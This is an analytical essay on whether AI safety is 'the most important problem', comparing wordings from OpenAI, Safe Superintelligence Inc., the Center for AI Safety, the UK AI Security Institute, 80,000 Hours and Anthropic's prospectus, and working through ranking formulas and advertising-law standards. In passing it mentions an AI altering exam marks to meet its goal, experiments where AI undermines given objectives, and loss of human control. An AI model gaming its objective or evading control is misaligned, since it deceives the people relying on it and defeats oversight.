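# Judging the claim that AI safety is the most important problem

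## What AI organisations say about the importance of their work

AI safety is work to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse, accident or loss of human control. Companies that build AI, institutes that study it and career advisers often call this the most important problem of our time, or one of the most important. For example, in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a new research team to align superintelligence, a task it called "one of the most important unsolved technical problems of our time". In June 2024 the founders of a new company, Safe Superintelligence Inc., wrote on its website that building safe superintelligence "is the most important technical problem of our time".

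Ilya Sutskever had a hand in both statements. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he wrote the 2023 announcement with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. He left in May 2024 and, VentureBeat reported, started the new company with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple. The new company's statement, eleven months after OpenAI's, dropped "one of" and "unsolved". It was also about a different problem, which is probably the bigger difference. OpenAI's claim was about keeping a superintelligent system under control. The new company gave first place to *building* a safe one, and planned to advance capabilities (what the systems can do) "as fast as possible" so long as safety stayed ahead. Someone who thinks superintelligence should not be built yet can therefore accept the 2023 claim but reject the 2024 one.

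### The basic terms

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It was hypothetical when both companies wrote about it, though OpenAI thought it could arrive within the decade and Sutskever's company said it was "within reach".

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. If a headteacher tells an AI system to raise the school's exam results and the system alters the marks, that is a failure of alignment. A system that helps a terrorist design a weapon is doing what its user intends, so the problem is misuse. AI safety covers both, and organisations that speak of "AI risk" may mean either or both.

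An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects. A dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would count as such a loss, even if everyone survived.

Expected value is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. A project with one chance in a thousand of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives, the same as a project certain to save a thousand. People who reason this way give a lot of weight to an unlikely catastrophe if it is large enough.

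Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out where money or effort does the most good. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, named after the rough number of working hours in a career, came out of that movement.

A priority claim is a statement that one problem deserves resources ahead of others. Organisations in and around AI have made priority claims of varying strength.

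### From first place to no place

The widest claim comes from 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* states that the risks of advanced AI "rank highest among the world's most pressing problems", with examples including people losing control of autonomous systems and dictators using AI to concentrate power. The ranking isn't restricted to technical problems, so it also covers malaria and climate change. AI has held the top place since 2016, according to its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025). For most of that time the entry chiefly concerned AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. The 2025 revision added small groups using AI to seize power, near the top of the list.

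The list of pressing problems that 80,000 Hours had online in 2026 puts loss of control to misaligned AI first, followed by AI-assisted seizures of power and then catastrophic pandemics. Next come several newer questions raised by AI, including the moral status of digital minds. Great-power war, factory farming, the suffering of wild animals, cheaply preventable disease in poor countries and climate change rank lower. The charity uses "pressing" to mean how much good one additional person could do by working on a problem, which it judges by the problem's scale, neglectedness and solvability. It regards even the lowest-ranked problems as far more pressing than most of what people work on, and it is "pretty sure" that the order is "incorrect in at least some ways".

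The statement with the most famous signatories is much more cautious. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence open letter saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside" other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that they kept the letter short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion.

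The letter lists AI alongside two other dangers without ranking them, so someone who ranks pandemics first could sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, describing the coalition of signatories as "establishing" extinction risk from AI as "one of the world's most important problems". But the signatories signed the letter, and their signatures should not be counted as endorsements of the press release.

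Governments later made similar claims. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state research body, runs a fund for alignment research called the Alignment Project. Ministers announced it on 30 July 2025, with over £15 million in funding, in the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. They described a growing global consensus that alignment is "one of the most urgent technical challenges of our time". The institute repeats that wording on the project's site, which puts the fund at over £27 million and lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the backers. The list of backers is weak evidence of consensus, because organisations that pay into an alignment fund are the ones most likely to think alignment urgent. The call for applications, the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, makes a narrower claim. It calls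 alignment "one of AI's most urgent problems", which ranks it only against other problems of AI.

The project's advisers and partners used their own wording. Sydney Levine, a visiting research scientist at Google DeepMind, and Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research group Redwood Research, both used a version of the phrase "one of the most important". Bengio, who founded the non-profit laboratory LawZero in 2025, called the project's research "a crucial investment" but did not rank it.

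Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has a reputation as the most safety-minded of the large AI companies. On the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share offering, it presents itself to investors as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. That purpose is "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit.

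In its IPO filing, Anthropic says it believes the spread of AI is "one of the largest opportunities in history", as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic files for IPO, touting AI's ability to "improve how humans live"*. The filing covers the dangers among its risk factors, which fill about 94 of roughly 300 pages by the count of Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. There Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The full sentence, printed in Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), is more guarded than the headlines, because Anthropic attributes the concern to people inside and outside the company and makes the danger conditional on inadequate safeguards. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that the company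 mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it was playing the danger down.

In order of strength, the wordings run from first place among all the world's problems to no ranking at all:

| Speaker | Date | Exact words | Occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Undated; AI at the top since 2016 | "rank highest among the world's most pressing problems" | Career advice |
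| Safe Superintelligence Inc. | June 2024 | "the most important technical problem of our time" | Company launch and hiring call |
| Center for AI Safety | 30 May 2023 | "one of the world's most important problems" | Press release for the open letter |
| OpenAI | 5 July 2023 | "one of the most important unsolved technical problems of our time" | Team launch and hiring call |
| Sydney Levine, on the site of the UK AI Security Institute | Undated | "one of the most important scientific and technical challenges of our time" | Adviser's endorsement of the fund |
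| Buck Shlegeris, on the same site | Undated | "one of the most important technological problems of our time" | Adviser's endorsement of the fund |
| Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the institute | 30 July 2025 | "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" | Launch of the fund |
| UK government | 30 July 2025 | "one of the most urgent technical challenges of our time" | Launch of the fund |
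| Signatories of the Center for AI Safety's statement | 30 May 2023 | "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" | Open letter |
| Mark Greaves of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder | 30 July 2025 | "a great scientific challenge of our time" | Launch of the fund |
| UK government | Undated | "one of AI's most urgent problems" | Funding call |
| Anthropic, as Nolan quotes it | 26 October 2026 | "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | Stock-market prospectus |

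The middle of this order is debatable, because Irving's "urgent" is more about timing than size, and his sentence, unlike the government's, is not limited to technical challenges.

### The reasons they give, and what they want from the reader

The strength of an organisation's claim is a poor guide to how much argument it offers. The website of Safe Superintelligence Inc. is a couple of hundred words long and contains no argument for the ranking, though the opening assertion that superintelligence is within reach comes closest. The founders use the rest to explain why their company suits the task (one product, no short-term commercial pressure) and to recruit engineers, offering them the chance to "do your life's work".

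OpenAI was also recruiting, but Leike and Sutskever gave reasons for thinking the work was important. The main alignment method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. Leike and Sutskever argued that people will not be able to do this reliably for systems much smarter than themselves, so the method will fail when failure could lead to human disempowerment or extinction.

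OpenAI's team planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. Training it would require other AI systems to help people evaluate work too difficult for them to check alone. The team would then search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in the model's internal workings, and finally train some misaligned models deliberately to test whether its methods caught them. OpenAI set a four-year deadline and pledged a fifth of the computing power it had already secured, but disbanded the team within a year.

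OpenAI makes a reasonably coherent case that alignment is a serious, open problem, but it doesn't show that alignment is "one of the most important". That claim is a comparison, and OpenAI compared alignment with nothing else. It also said that the problem is tractable and that machine-learning experts could make enormous contributions even if they were new to alignment. Those are good reasons for a particular engineer to apply, wherever alignment ranks among the world's technical problems.

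The Center for AI Safety did name the problems it was comparing AI risk with. Its open letter is too short to give reasons, and the accompanying press release relies mostly on analogy. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, compared the situation with the years before the atomic bomb, and pointed out that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19. These analogies support preparing early for a danger that has not yet arrived, but they don't help much in judging how likely this danger is, and a sceptic could list feared catastrophes that never came. The two companies had wanted job applications, whereas Hendrycks wanted governments and the industry to take global action, with the same level of effort that the world has put into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

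The UK institute gives reasons similar to OpenAI's and adds some evidence. It says that present methods for training and controlling AI are likely to be insufficient for later systems, and that small-scale experiments already show signs that advanced AI could actively undermine the objectives people give it. Ministers also give a commercial reason in their press release. They say that lack of trust holds back the adoption of AI, so solving alignment would help Britain keep its competitive edge. That argument could persuade a reader who doesn't care about existential risk. The institute invites researchers to apply for grants, typically of £50,000 to £1 million, and asks governments, philanthropists and companies to contribute money.

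80,000 Hours gives by far the fullest account. It argues that AI may be the most consequential development in history, that the worst outcomes could be as bad as extinction and could come soon, and that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing the risks. It also says that its ranking depends on its views about the speed and impact of AI, existential risk, future generations and backing uncertain projects. For a reader who rejects these views, AI should stand out less, and factory farming and global health should rank higher. If that reader also gives no moral weight to animals, global health might come first.

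The charity asks people to change careers, which is a large request, but it qualifies this. It does not want everyone to work on the top problem, and it thinks that good personal fit can make a hundredfold difference to what someone achieves. This is the only entry in the table that includes instructions for overturning its claim.

Anthropic's prospectus is a different kind of document. Securities law requires a company to tell buyers of its shares what could go wrong, and the cover refers them to the risk factors. The sentence about existential risk is therefore evidence that Anthropic considers the danger real enough to disclose, but it does not show where the company would rank that danger among the world's problems.

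### Autumn 2026

Most of these texts were read by engineers, grant applicants or career-changers, although the 2023 open letter made headlines. The audience became far larger in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He complained that the company and its competitors were not acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, quotes him accusing AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". His post had over 115 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon told Axios that he had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, and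 so had nothing to gain from talking up its value.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not have a plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). That is a striking concession from someone in that job, and it came three years into the four that OpenAI had once allowed for solving the core of the problem.

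Within days of Coxon's post, the chief executives of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown. In *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe a surge of public attention that began with the post and grew with the executives' statements. They write for the Center for AI Safety's newsletter and have wanted such attention for years, but the post's reach is hard to dispute. In *The AI Tipping Point*, published in *Time*, Perrigo (2026) considers whether companies and governments could agree to act.

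This new audience heard a different message from the statements of 2023 and 2024. In the remarks the press quoted most, Coxon said that the danger was extreme and that the people responsible were behaving recklessly. He did not rank AI safety against other problems in those remarks, and what he said can be true whether or not it comes ahead of pandemics or poverty. The request had also changed from "join us" to "slow down".

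*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, in an initial public offering that raised more than $81 billion, the largest on record. The day before, the Center for AI Safety had released a statement criticising the risks that Anthropic was taking, and over a thousand people signed it, including Nobel laureates. At the opening bell, Amodei promised to pace the company's work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" in its safety.

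According to Direct Message News, politicians and investors drew different lessons from the same warnings. Senator Bernie Sanders saw AI builders' own admissions as a reason to pause advanced AI development. Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted closer scrutiny before the risks reached the public capital markets. The investor David Sacks, who has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage, wanted to delay the share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

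## What a "most important problem" claim must specify

Two people can agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about whether AI safety is the most important problem. One might be comparing it with other technical problems, and the other with malaria and climate change. Or one might be judging importance by the harm AI could do, and the other by what another thousand researchers would achieve. Nobody can test the claim until the speaker specifies five things.

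Someone who claims that AI safety is the most important problem must specify the comparison class, which is the set of problems that AI safety is supposed to outrank. They must also say what quantity the ranking measures, such as total harm (the damage a problem will do if nobody solves it) or marginal value (the good that the next person or dollar would do). They need to specify the resource and who holds it, because the best use of a government's budget may be a poor use of one chemist's career. They also need to give a period, since rankings go out of date. Finally, they must state the values behind the ranking, including whether people who don't exist yet count and how much a chicken's welfare counts relative to a person's.

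A problem's total harm is often a poor guide to the marginal value of working on it. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference*, Britain's National Health Service is willing to spend over $1 million to save a life, whereas the best charities in poor countries can save a child's life for about $3,000. So the next $1 million might save one life in the British system and over 300 through the charities. British hospitals are still important, since a great many people would die if they closed. But taxpayers already fund the cheap ways of saving lives there, so only expensive ones remain for the next million.

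A ranking of problems can depend heavily on when it is made and what period it covers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research made no further progress. Anyone who had based a ranking on his old figure would have had to redo it that month. In 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, from June 2026, Irving says he thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. If he is right, a ranking for the next three years could look quite different from one for the century, since work such as training doctoral students would produce results too late.

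80,000 Hours more or less specifies all five. It ranks global problems by what one more person choosing a career could do, expects to revise the list, and sets out its values. It also acknowledges that the ranking depends heavily on its audience, and that if everyone followed its advice, the list "would need to be totally different".

### Three sentences with blanks

The best-known sentences from Safe Superintelligence Inc., OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety leave much more open. In the table, "blank" means the sentence itself contains no answer, and anything after the word "blank" comes from the surrounding text.

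| | Safe Superintelligence Inc. | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison class | Technical problems | Unsolved technical problems | "Societal-scale risks", with pandemics and nuclear war as examples |
| Quantity ranked | Blank | Blank | Partly blank: the harm is extinction, but there is no measure of its likelihood or of what more work would achieve |
| Resource and holder | Blank; the page recruits engineers and researchers | Blank; the post recruits machine-learning experts and commits a fifth of the company's secured computing power | Blank beyond "global"; the press release appeals to governments and the AI industry |
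| Period | "Our time" | "Our time"; the post sets a four-year goal | Blank |
| Values | Blank | Blank | Blank |

OpenAI's "one of" also leaves the ranking unclear, since it could mean the top three or the top fifty. "Our time" could mean a decade or a lifetime.

Both companies compare only technical problems, which excludes a competing problem within AI safety itself. OpenAI wrote that managing the risks of superintelligence would take new institutions for governance as well as a solution to alignment. Creating those institutions is a political problem, so it could matter more than alignment without making either company's sentence false.

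The Center for AI Safety's statement committed its signatories to the least. It leaves out the values behind the claim, but this matters little because hardly any moral view is indifferent to extinction. It also leaves out how much priority AI should get, which matters more because a health ministry can't tell from "a global priority" whether to move money from pandemics to AI. But these omissions are useful in a statement meant to open up discussion, because someone who cares only about people alive today and someone who cares about the next million years could both sign it.

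### From the problem to the organisation

Announcements tend to run three claims together:

1. This problem is the most important.
2. Work on it is the best use of the next person or dollar.
3. This organisation's work is that use.

Safe Superintelligence Inc. makes the first claim and then says "Join us" on a single short page. OpenAI put its superlative claim under the heading "Join us", a few lines above a request to apply.

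In this invented example, the first claim is true and the second is false. Suppose disease A kills a million people a year and disease B kills 50,000. Governments spend $10 billion a year on A, and health workers have already vaccinated everyone they can reach cheaply, so another $1 million would save 10 lives. B gets $5 million a year, and another $1 million would buy vaccines that save 200 lives. A is 20 times as large a problem as B, but a donor with $1 million does 20 times as much good by spending it on B.

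The third claim can be false even if the others are true. If a charity that works on B spends its money on a hospital wing and saves five lives per $1 million, the donor would do better to fund ordinary work on A.

The largest problem may also offer the best use of the next dollar, but that needs a separate argument. 80,000 Hours thinks this is the case for AI, partly because only about 1,000 people work on alignment and control. People who care about AI safety can disagree. Transformer reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in the field because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. He thinks the current strategies will be enough, but he could still think that keeping AI under human control matters more than anything else. AI researchers drew a similar distinction in a survey, calling alignment important but not more valuable to work on than other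 problems.

To support the third claim, Safe Superintelligence Inc. cites its single product and its freedom from short-term commercial pressure. Those might be reasons to choose it over a lab that sells a chatbot, but an engineer could also work with people who aren't building superintelligence. Irving co-founded a non-profit, Resolution, to pursue neglected research bets. In the same interview, he discussed whether governments should slow AI development until researchers know which methods they can trust. An engineer who accepts the first two claims still has to choose between the company, a non-profit like Irving's and a campaign for a slowdown.

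### What "building safe superintelligence" names

Alignment only reduces a danger, whereas "building safe superintelligence" also includes creating that danger, because the problem of controlling a superintelligent system arises only if someone builds one.

That leaves at least two readings. Perhaps somebody will build superintelligence whatever this company does, and it matters enormously that the first one is safe. Or perhaps the world needs the benefits of superintelligence, so building it is a large part of what makes the problem important. OpenAI made this second kind of claim alongside its warning when it wrote that superintelligence could help solve many of the world's most important problems. Safe Superintelligence Inc. doesn't say which it means, and the two readings need different evidence. For the first, the company has to show that its own entry won't speed up the race. For the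 second, it has to show that the benefits are worth the risk of going ahead now.

A company can build a safer system and still make the world more dangerous. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence this decade, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do. The overall risk is 10%. A new company then enters with better safety methods, which cut the chance of catastrophe to 15%, but its progress and the competition it provokes raise the chance that someone builds superintelligence to 80%. The overall risk is now 12%. These figures are invented, and with different ones the company would reduce the risk, so having "safe" in its name doesn't show which effect it has.

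In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) warned that naive attempts to advance AI safety can backfire, and they wanted researchers to aim to improve the balance between safety and general capabilities. By that standard, a company that advances both would have to show that the balance had improved. Safe Superintelligence Inc. promises to keep safety ahead of capabilities, but it names no common unit for the two and doesn't explain how anyone would notice that safety had fallen behind. OpenAI did at least specify in a footnote that it would count the problem as solved only if it could also convince the machine-learning and safety community with evidence and arguments.

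### Hamming's condition

Some people mean something narrower by "important". In his 1986 talk *You and Your Research*, the mathematician Richard Hamming urged scientists to ask themselves what the important problems in their field were, and he counted a problem as important only if one had "a reasonable attack" on it. He denied that time travel, teleportation and antigravity were important problems, because nobody had a way to attack them, even though each would bring a physicist a Nobel Prize and any amount of money.

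Hamming was advising individual scientists who wanted to do great work, and for them the condition makes sense, because a physicist who spends forty years on antigravity will probably have nothing to show for it. It works less well as advice to a whole society. If astronomers found an asteroid on course for Earth and nobody knew how to deflect it, most people would call that an important problem, and the first job would be to look for an attack.

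OpenAI claimed to have a reasonable attack on alignment when it called the problem tractable. Leike and Sutskever pointed to promising ideas from preliminary experiments, increasingly useful metrics and the chance to study many of the problems in existing models, but they also said that nobody had a solution and that the field needed breakthroughs. Three years later, according to 80,000 Hours, Irving thought the companies' alignment plans might work but saw no compelling evidence that they would. Whether that counts as a reasonable attack probably depends on how strictly one defines "reasonable". Safe Superintelligence Inc. promises "revolutionary engineering and scientific breakthroughs" but describes no attack.

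Hamming's condition is also difficult to apply to a danger that people are creating themselves. Physicists can ignore antigravity without causing harm. If alignment turned out to have no reasonable attack, it would not count as an important problem under Hamming's condition, but the case for not building superintelligence would become much stronger. Hamming's sense of "important" therefore helps a researcher decide where to work, but it is a poor guide to how worried anyone should be. The usual method of ranking world problems avoids this confusion by scoring scale separately from solvability.

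### Where a problem begins and ends

A problem's rank also depends on how the speaker draws its boundaries. Malaria is part of global health, so global health must be at least as large a problem. But malaria can still rank higher on marginal value, for example if an extra $1 million would save 300 lives when spent on malaria and 100 when spread evenly over global health. Broad boundaries generally raise a problem's rank by total harm, while narrowing them to an unusually promising part raises its rank by marginal value. A speaker could therefore choose boundaries that produce the ranking they want.

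The number of people working on AI safety depends on which risks are included. 80,000 Hours counts fewer than 10,000 people working on all the risks of AI, and 1,000 working on alignment and control. Just a handful work on preventing small groups from using AI to seize power. Each count may be right for its own problem, but comparing the harm from every catastrophe AI might cause with only the 1,000 people in alignment and control would make AI look about ten times as neglected as it is.

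Spending figures are just as sensitive to what they count. 80,000 Hours puts spending on preventing engineered pandemics at $1–2 billion a year and says this is 1/500th of what climate change gets, which implies $500 billion to $1 trillion a year for climate change. But its career guide puts *philanthropic* spending on climate change at roughly $6–10 billion. Both can be true, since the larger figure presumably includes government and business spending. But a donor who compared total spending on one problem with philanthropic spending on another would get a badly distorted result.

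The boundaries of alignment are unclear even to specialists. In an October 2025 talk, written up in *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*, Irving took the usual definition, that AI systems should do what humans want, and asked which humans, on what topics, and what "want" means. A lab that gets a system to obey its owner has solved one version of the problem, but it may have worsened the version in which "humans" means everyone. OpenAI defined the problem fairly narrowly in 2023, when it gave misuse, economic disruption, disinformation and bias to other teams, so its "most important" claim covers only what remained.

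### Whether a single ranking exists

Some people doubt that there is a fact about which problem is the most important. Several might tie, or the values at stake might be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them all. In that case, two problems could fail to be equally important even though neither is more important than the other. For example, someone comparing reducing the risk of extinction with ending the suffering of farmed animals might be unable to put either first. If the two were exactly equal, a small change, such as a few more animals on the farms, would make one more important. If such a change doesn't do that, the two aren't equally important.

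This is a serious objection to calling anything "the most important problem", because if two problems at the top are tied or incommensurable, neither is more important than all the others. A problem could still be "one of the most important" if no other problem is more important, and several problems can meet that condition at once. The objection therefore applies to Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s claim but not to OpenAI's hedged one. It also leaves some comparisons possible, since someone who can't rank extinction against animal suffering can still rank both above potholes.

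80,000 Hours replies that people and governments will put some problems ahead of others even if they refuse to compare them, because a person has one career and a government has one budget. The charity believes that careful research will at least do better than choosing at random.

The reply seems right about choices, but it doesn't show that a true ranking exists. People often choose between incommensurable options, such as careers in music and medicine, and they can do so sensibly without believing that one is better. They might go by their talents or, in a large group, divide the work. 80,000 Hours itself gives reasons for readers to spread out across problems. The more people work on a problem, the less each newcomer adds, and someone who explores a new area may find that it deserves more attention than anyone thought. So the reply justifies ranking problems as a rough aid to decisions,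 which is how the charity presents its own ranking. A company that announces "the most important technical problem of our time" as a plain fact needs a stronger argument.

### The standard that advertisers have to meet

Courts and regulators have had to decide when advertisers' superlative claims need evidence. Papa John's, an American pizza chain, used the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." Its rival Pizza Hut sued for false advertising and won before a jury, but a federal appeals court reversed the verdict. Jolly (2000), in *Pizza Hut, Inc. versus Papa John's International, Inc*, held that a statement of fact has to be specific and measurable, so that someone could prove it false. Puffery is legal, and Jolly divided it into boasts that no reasonable buyer would be justified in relying on and claims of superiority so vague that they can only be opinion. "Better pizza" was puffery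 because nobody can measure "better".

In some advertisements, however, Papa John's gave the word a meaning by telling customers, truthfully, that it used fresh-packed tomatoes, fresh dough and filtered water, while competitors used tomato paste, frozen dough and tap water. But the evidence at trial showed no measurable difference in the sauce or the dough, and Jolly concluded that in these advertisements the slogan had become a misleading statement of fact. Pizza Hut still lost, because it had no evidence that the claim affected what people bought.

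British rules require more of the advertiser. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) treats an unqualified superlative as a comparison with every competing product. Unless the claim is obvious puffery, the advertiser must hold evidence for it before publishing, and an objective claim must make clear in what respect the product is superior. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which writes the code, explains in *Types of claims* that the audience must also be able to check the comparison. The ASA wanted evidence for "the world's most powerful" beauty device, but accepted "the best since 2004" as a pillowcase maker's opinion of its own product. In *The Best Guide to Objective vs Subjective Claims in the Universe*, the ASA says it is likely to treat even softer wording, such as "one of the leading", as an objective claim.

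The closest parallel to a moral ranking is a 2019 advertisement by the animal rights group PETA, which claimed that "wool is just as cruel as fur". The advertising regulator doesn't arbitrate between ideologies, and it thought the public would recognise the claim as PETA's view. According to CAP's *Matters of opinion*, it still found the advertisement misleading because PETA had presented a direct comparison between two industries as fact without the evidence to support it.

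The AI organisations were not advertising consumer goods when they made these claims, so these rules apply only by analogy. "The most important technical problem of our time" looks like puffery by the American standard. But Safe Superintelligence Inc. would have difficulty using that defence, because it asks engineers to devote their life's work to the problem, and calling the claim puffery would mean that no reasonable engineer should rely on it.

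Researchers can investigate the specific claims OpenAI makes around its superlative, such as the one about human supervision, but those could all be true without establishing the ranking. Papa John's was in a similar position, since its tomatoes and fresh dough didn't establish that its pizza was better.

The Center for AI Safety's letter is vague enough to pass as opinion, but the headline of its press release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", is more like PETA's advertisement because, unlike the letter, it compares the size of two dangers. The ASA also forbids advertisers to suggest that everyone accepts a claim when informed opinion is significantly divided. The release's use of the word "establishing" is hard to reconcile with that rule, because a year earlier the center's director had written, in Hendrycks and Mazeika, that views on whether AI poses an existential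 risk "fall across the spectrum".

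## How scale, solvability and neglectedness produce a ranking

80,000 Hours makes the widest of these claims and supports it with a calculation. The method started at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* puts numbers on scale, solvability and neglectedness. The charity worked out the numbers with staff at the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford.

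### The formula

A donor or job-seeker wants to know how much good one extra unit of resources would do, where a unit might be a dollar or a year of someone's work. That is hard to estimate directly, so the charity splits it into three parts:

**Good done / extra unit** = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra unit)

The three brackets stand for scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. "% of problem solved" is on the bottom of the scale fraction and the top of the solvability fraction, so it cancels. "% increase in resources" likewise cancels between solvability and neglectedness. That leaves good done per extra unit of resources.

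Suppose a disease destroys a million years of healthy life every year, so solving 1% of it saves 10,000 years. Doubling the resources would solve 20% of it, or 0.2% for each 1% of extra resources. If 500 people already work on it, one newcomer adds 0.2% to the workforce. Multiplying 10,000 by 0.2 and by 0.2 again gives 400 years of healthy life saved by the newcomer each year. This matches a more direct calculation, in which doubling the workforce adds 500 people who together save 200,000 years, or 400 each.

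The formula is true by definition, just as distance equals speed multiplied by time. Someone who doubts that AI safety comes first has no reason to dispute the formula, only the numbers put into it.

### Scoring AI safety twice

Those numbers vary enormously from problem to problem, so 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale. Two extra points mean ten times as much, and one extra point means roughly three times as much. Adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the factors, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

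For scale, a problem gets 16 points if solving it would cut the risk of human extinction by ten percentage points, 14 for one percentage point, and fewer for smaller reductions. Scorers can also use other measures, such as years of healthy life. Saving a billion of those a year also earns 14 points, though the charity calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain. For solvability, a problem gets 8 points if doubling the work on it would solve all of it, 6 for a tenth and 4 for a hundredth. For neglectedness, it gets 6 points if 1,000 people work on it full-time and 4 if 10,000 do.

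If solving AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, which many experts would dispute, and doubling the work would solve a tenth of the problem, then the only figure left to estimate is how many people already work on it.

| | With 1,000 workers | With 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 16 | 16 |
| Solvability | 6 | 6 |
| Neglectedness | 6 | 4 |
| Total | 28 | 26 |
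| Cut in extinction risk from one extra worker | 0.001 percentage points | 0.0001 percentage points |

With 10,000 workers the total is two points lower, so the next person does a tenth as much good, even though the danger and the difficulty of the research are the same. The two headcounts are roughly the charity's own, the smaller for alignment and control and the larger for all AI risks.

The charity has treated a gap of three points or fewer as a close call, and has wanted a gap of four before feeling reasonably confident that one problem ranks above another. Two points would not settle a comparison on their own, but a decision about whom to count can account for two of those four points.

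The tenfold drop also assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of the workforce solves the same amount of the problem. Keeping solvability at 6 implies that going from 10,000 workers to 20,000 solves as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 would, so each newcomer to the larger field adds a tenth as much. 80,000 Hours thinks most problems behave roughly like this, because people take the best opportunities first.

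### Why the charity dropped the scores

80,000 Hours scored ten promising areas in 2016, and AI came top. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site for the movement, the charity concluded that AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than health in poor countries, which came last. That ratio corresponds to a lead of more than six points in its scores. The charity was still publishing scores in 2017 but later stopped.

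Arden Koehler, who as website director had the final say over the list, explained that the rough calculations had not really been driving the team's views and that the numbers gave "a misleading sense of precision". Koehler instead surveyed staff and outside advisers, started from the previous list and made a judgement call, without a vote or a formula for combining the answers. So readers can use the scale, solvability and neglectedness formula to see what kinds of consideration count, but they can't recalculate the website's ranking from it.

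The charity's claims about the size of AI's lead have come down too. 80,000 Hours now suggests that working on AI risk is plausibly 100 times as effective as working on the best global health programmes. Its reasoning starts from money. If two problems were equally large and one got 1% of the other's resources, an extra worker on it would be 100 times as useful, assuming logarithmic returns. The charity thinks AI risk is larger than that comparison assumes but also harder to reduce, and it adjusts for general reasons to distrust huge differences. In the same footnote, it supposes that 10,000 people could together lower the risk by one percentage point. Each would then save 8,000 lives, perhaps 20 times as many as someone could save by donating to global health throughout a career. The charity considers this a low estimate. Multiples of 20, 100 and 1,000 would all put AI well ahead of global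 health, but a method that can produce all three doesn't measure the lead very well.

In April 2025 the charity 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn to do as wide a range of tasks as people can. It no longer actively investigates problems unrelated to advanced AI, and it warns that its views on them are unlikely to stay current. This makes it hard to maintain a ranking, which needs up-to-date information about every problem on it. For example, the framework still puts spending against factory farming at under $100 million a year, while the charity's newer guide gives about $400 million, a difference that changes the score by more than a point. 80,000 Hours calls its focus on AI "a significant bet" that could fail if AI progress stalls or the dangers turn out smaller than it expects.

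### How neglected AI safety is now

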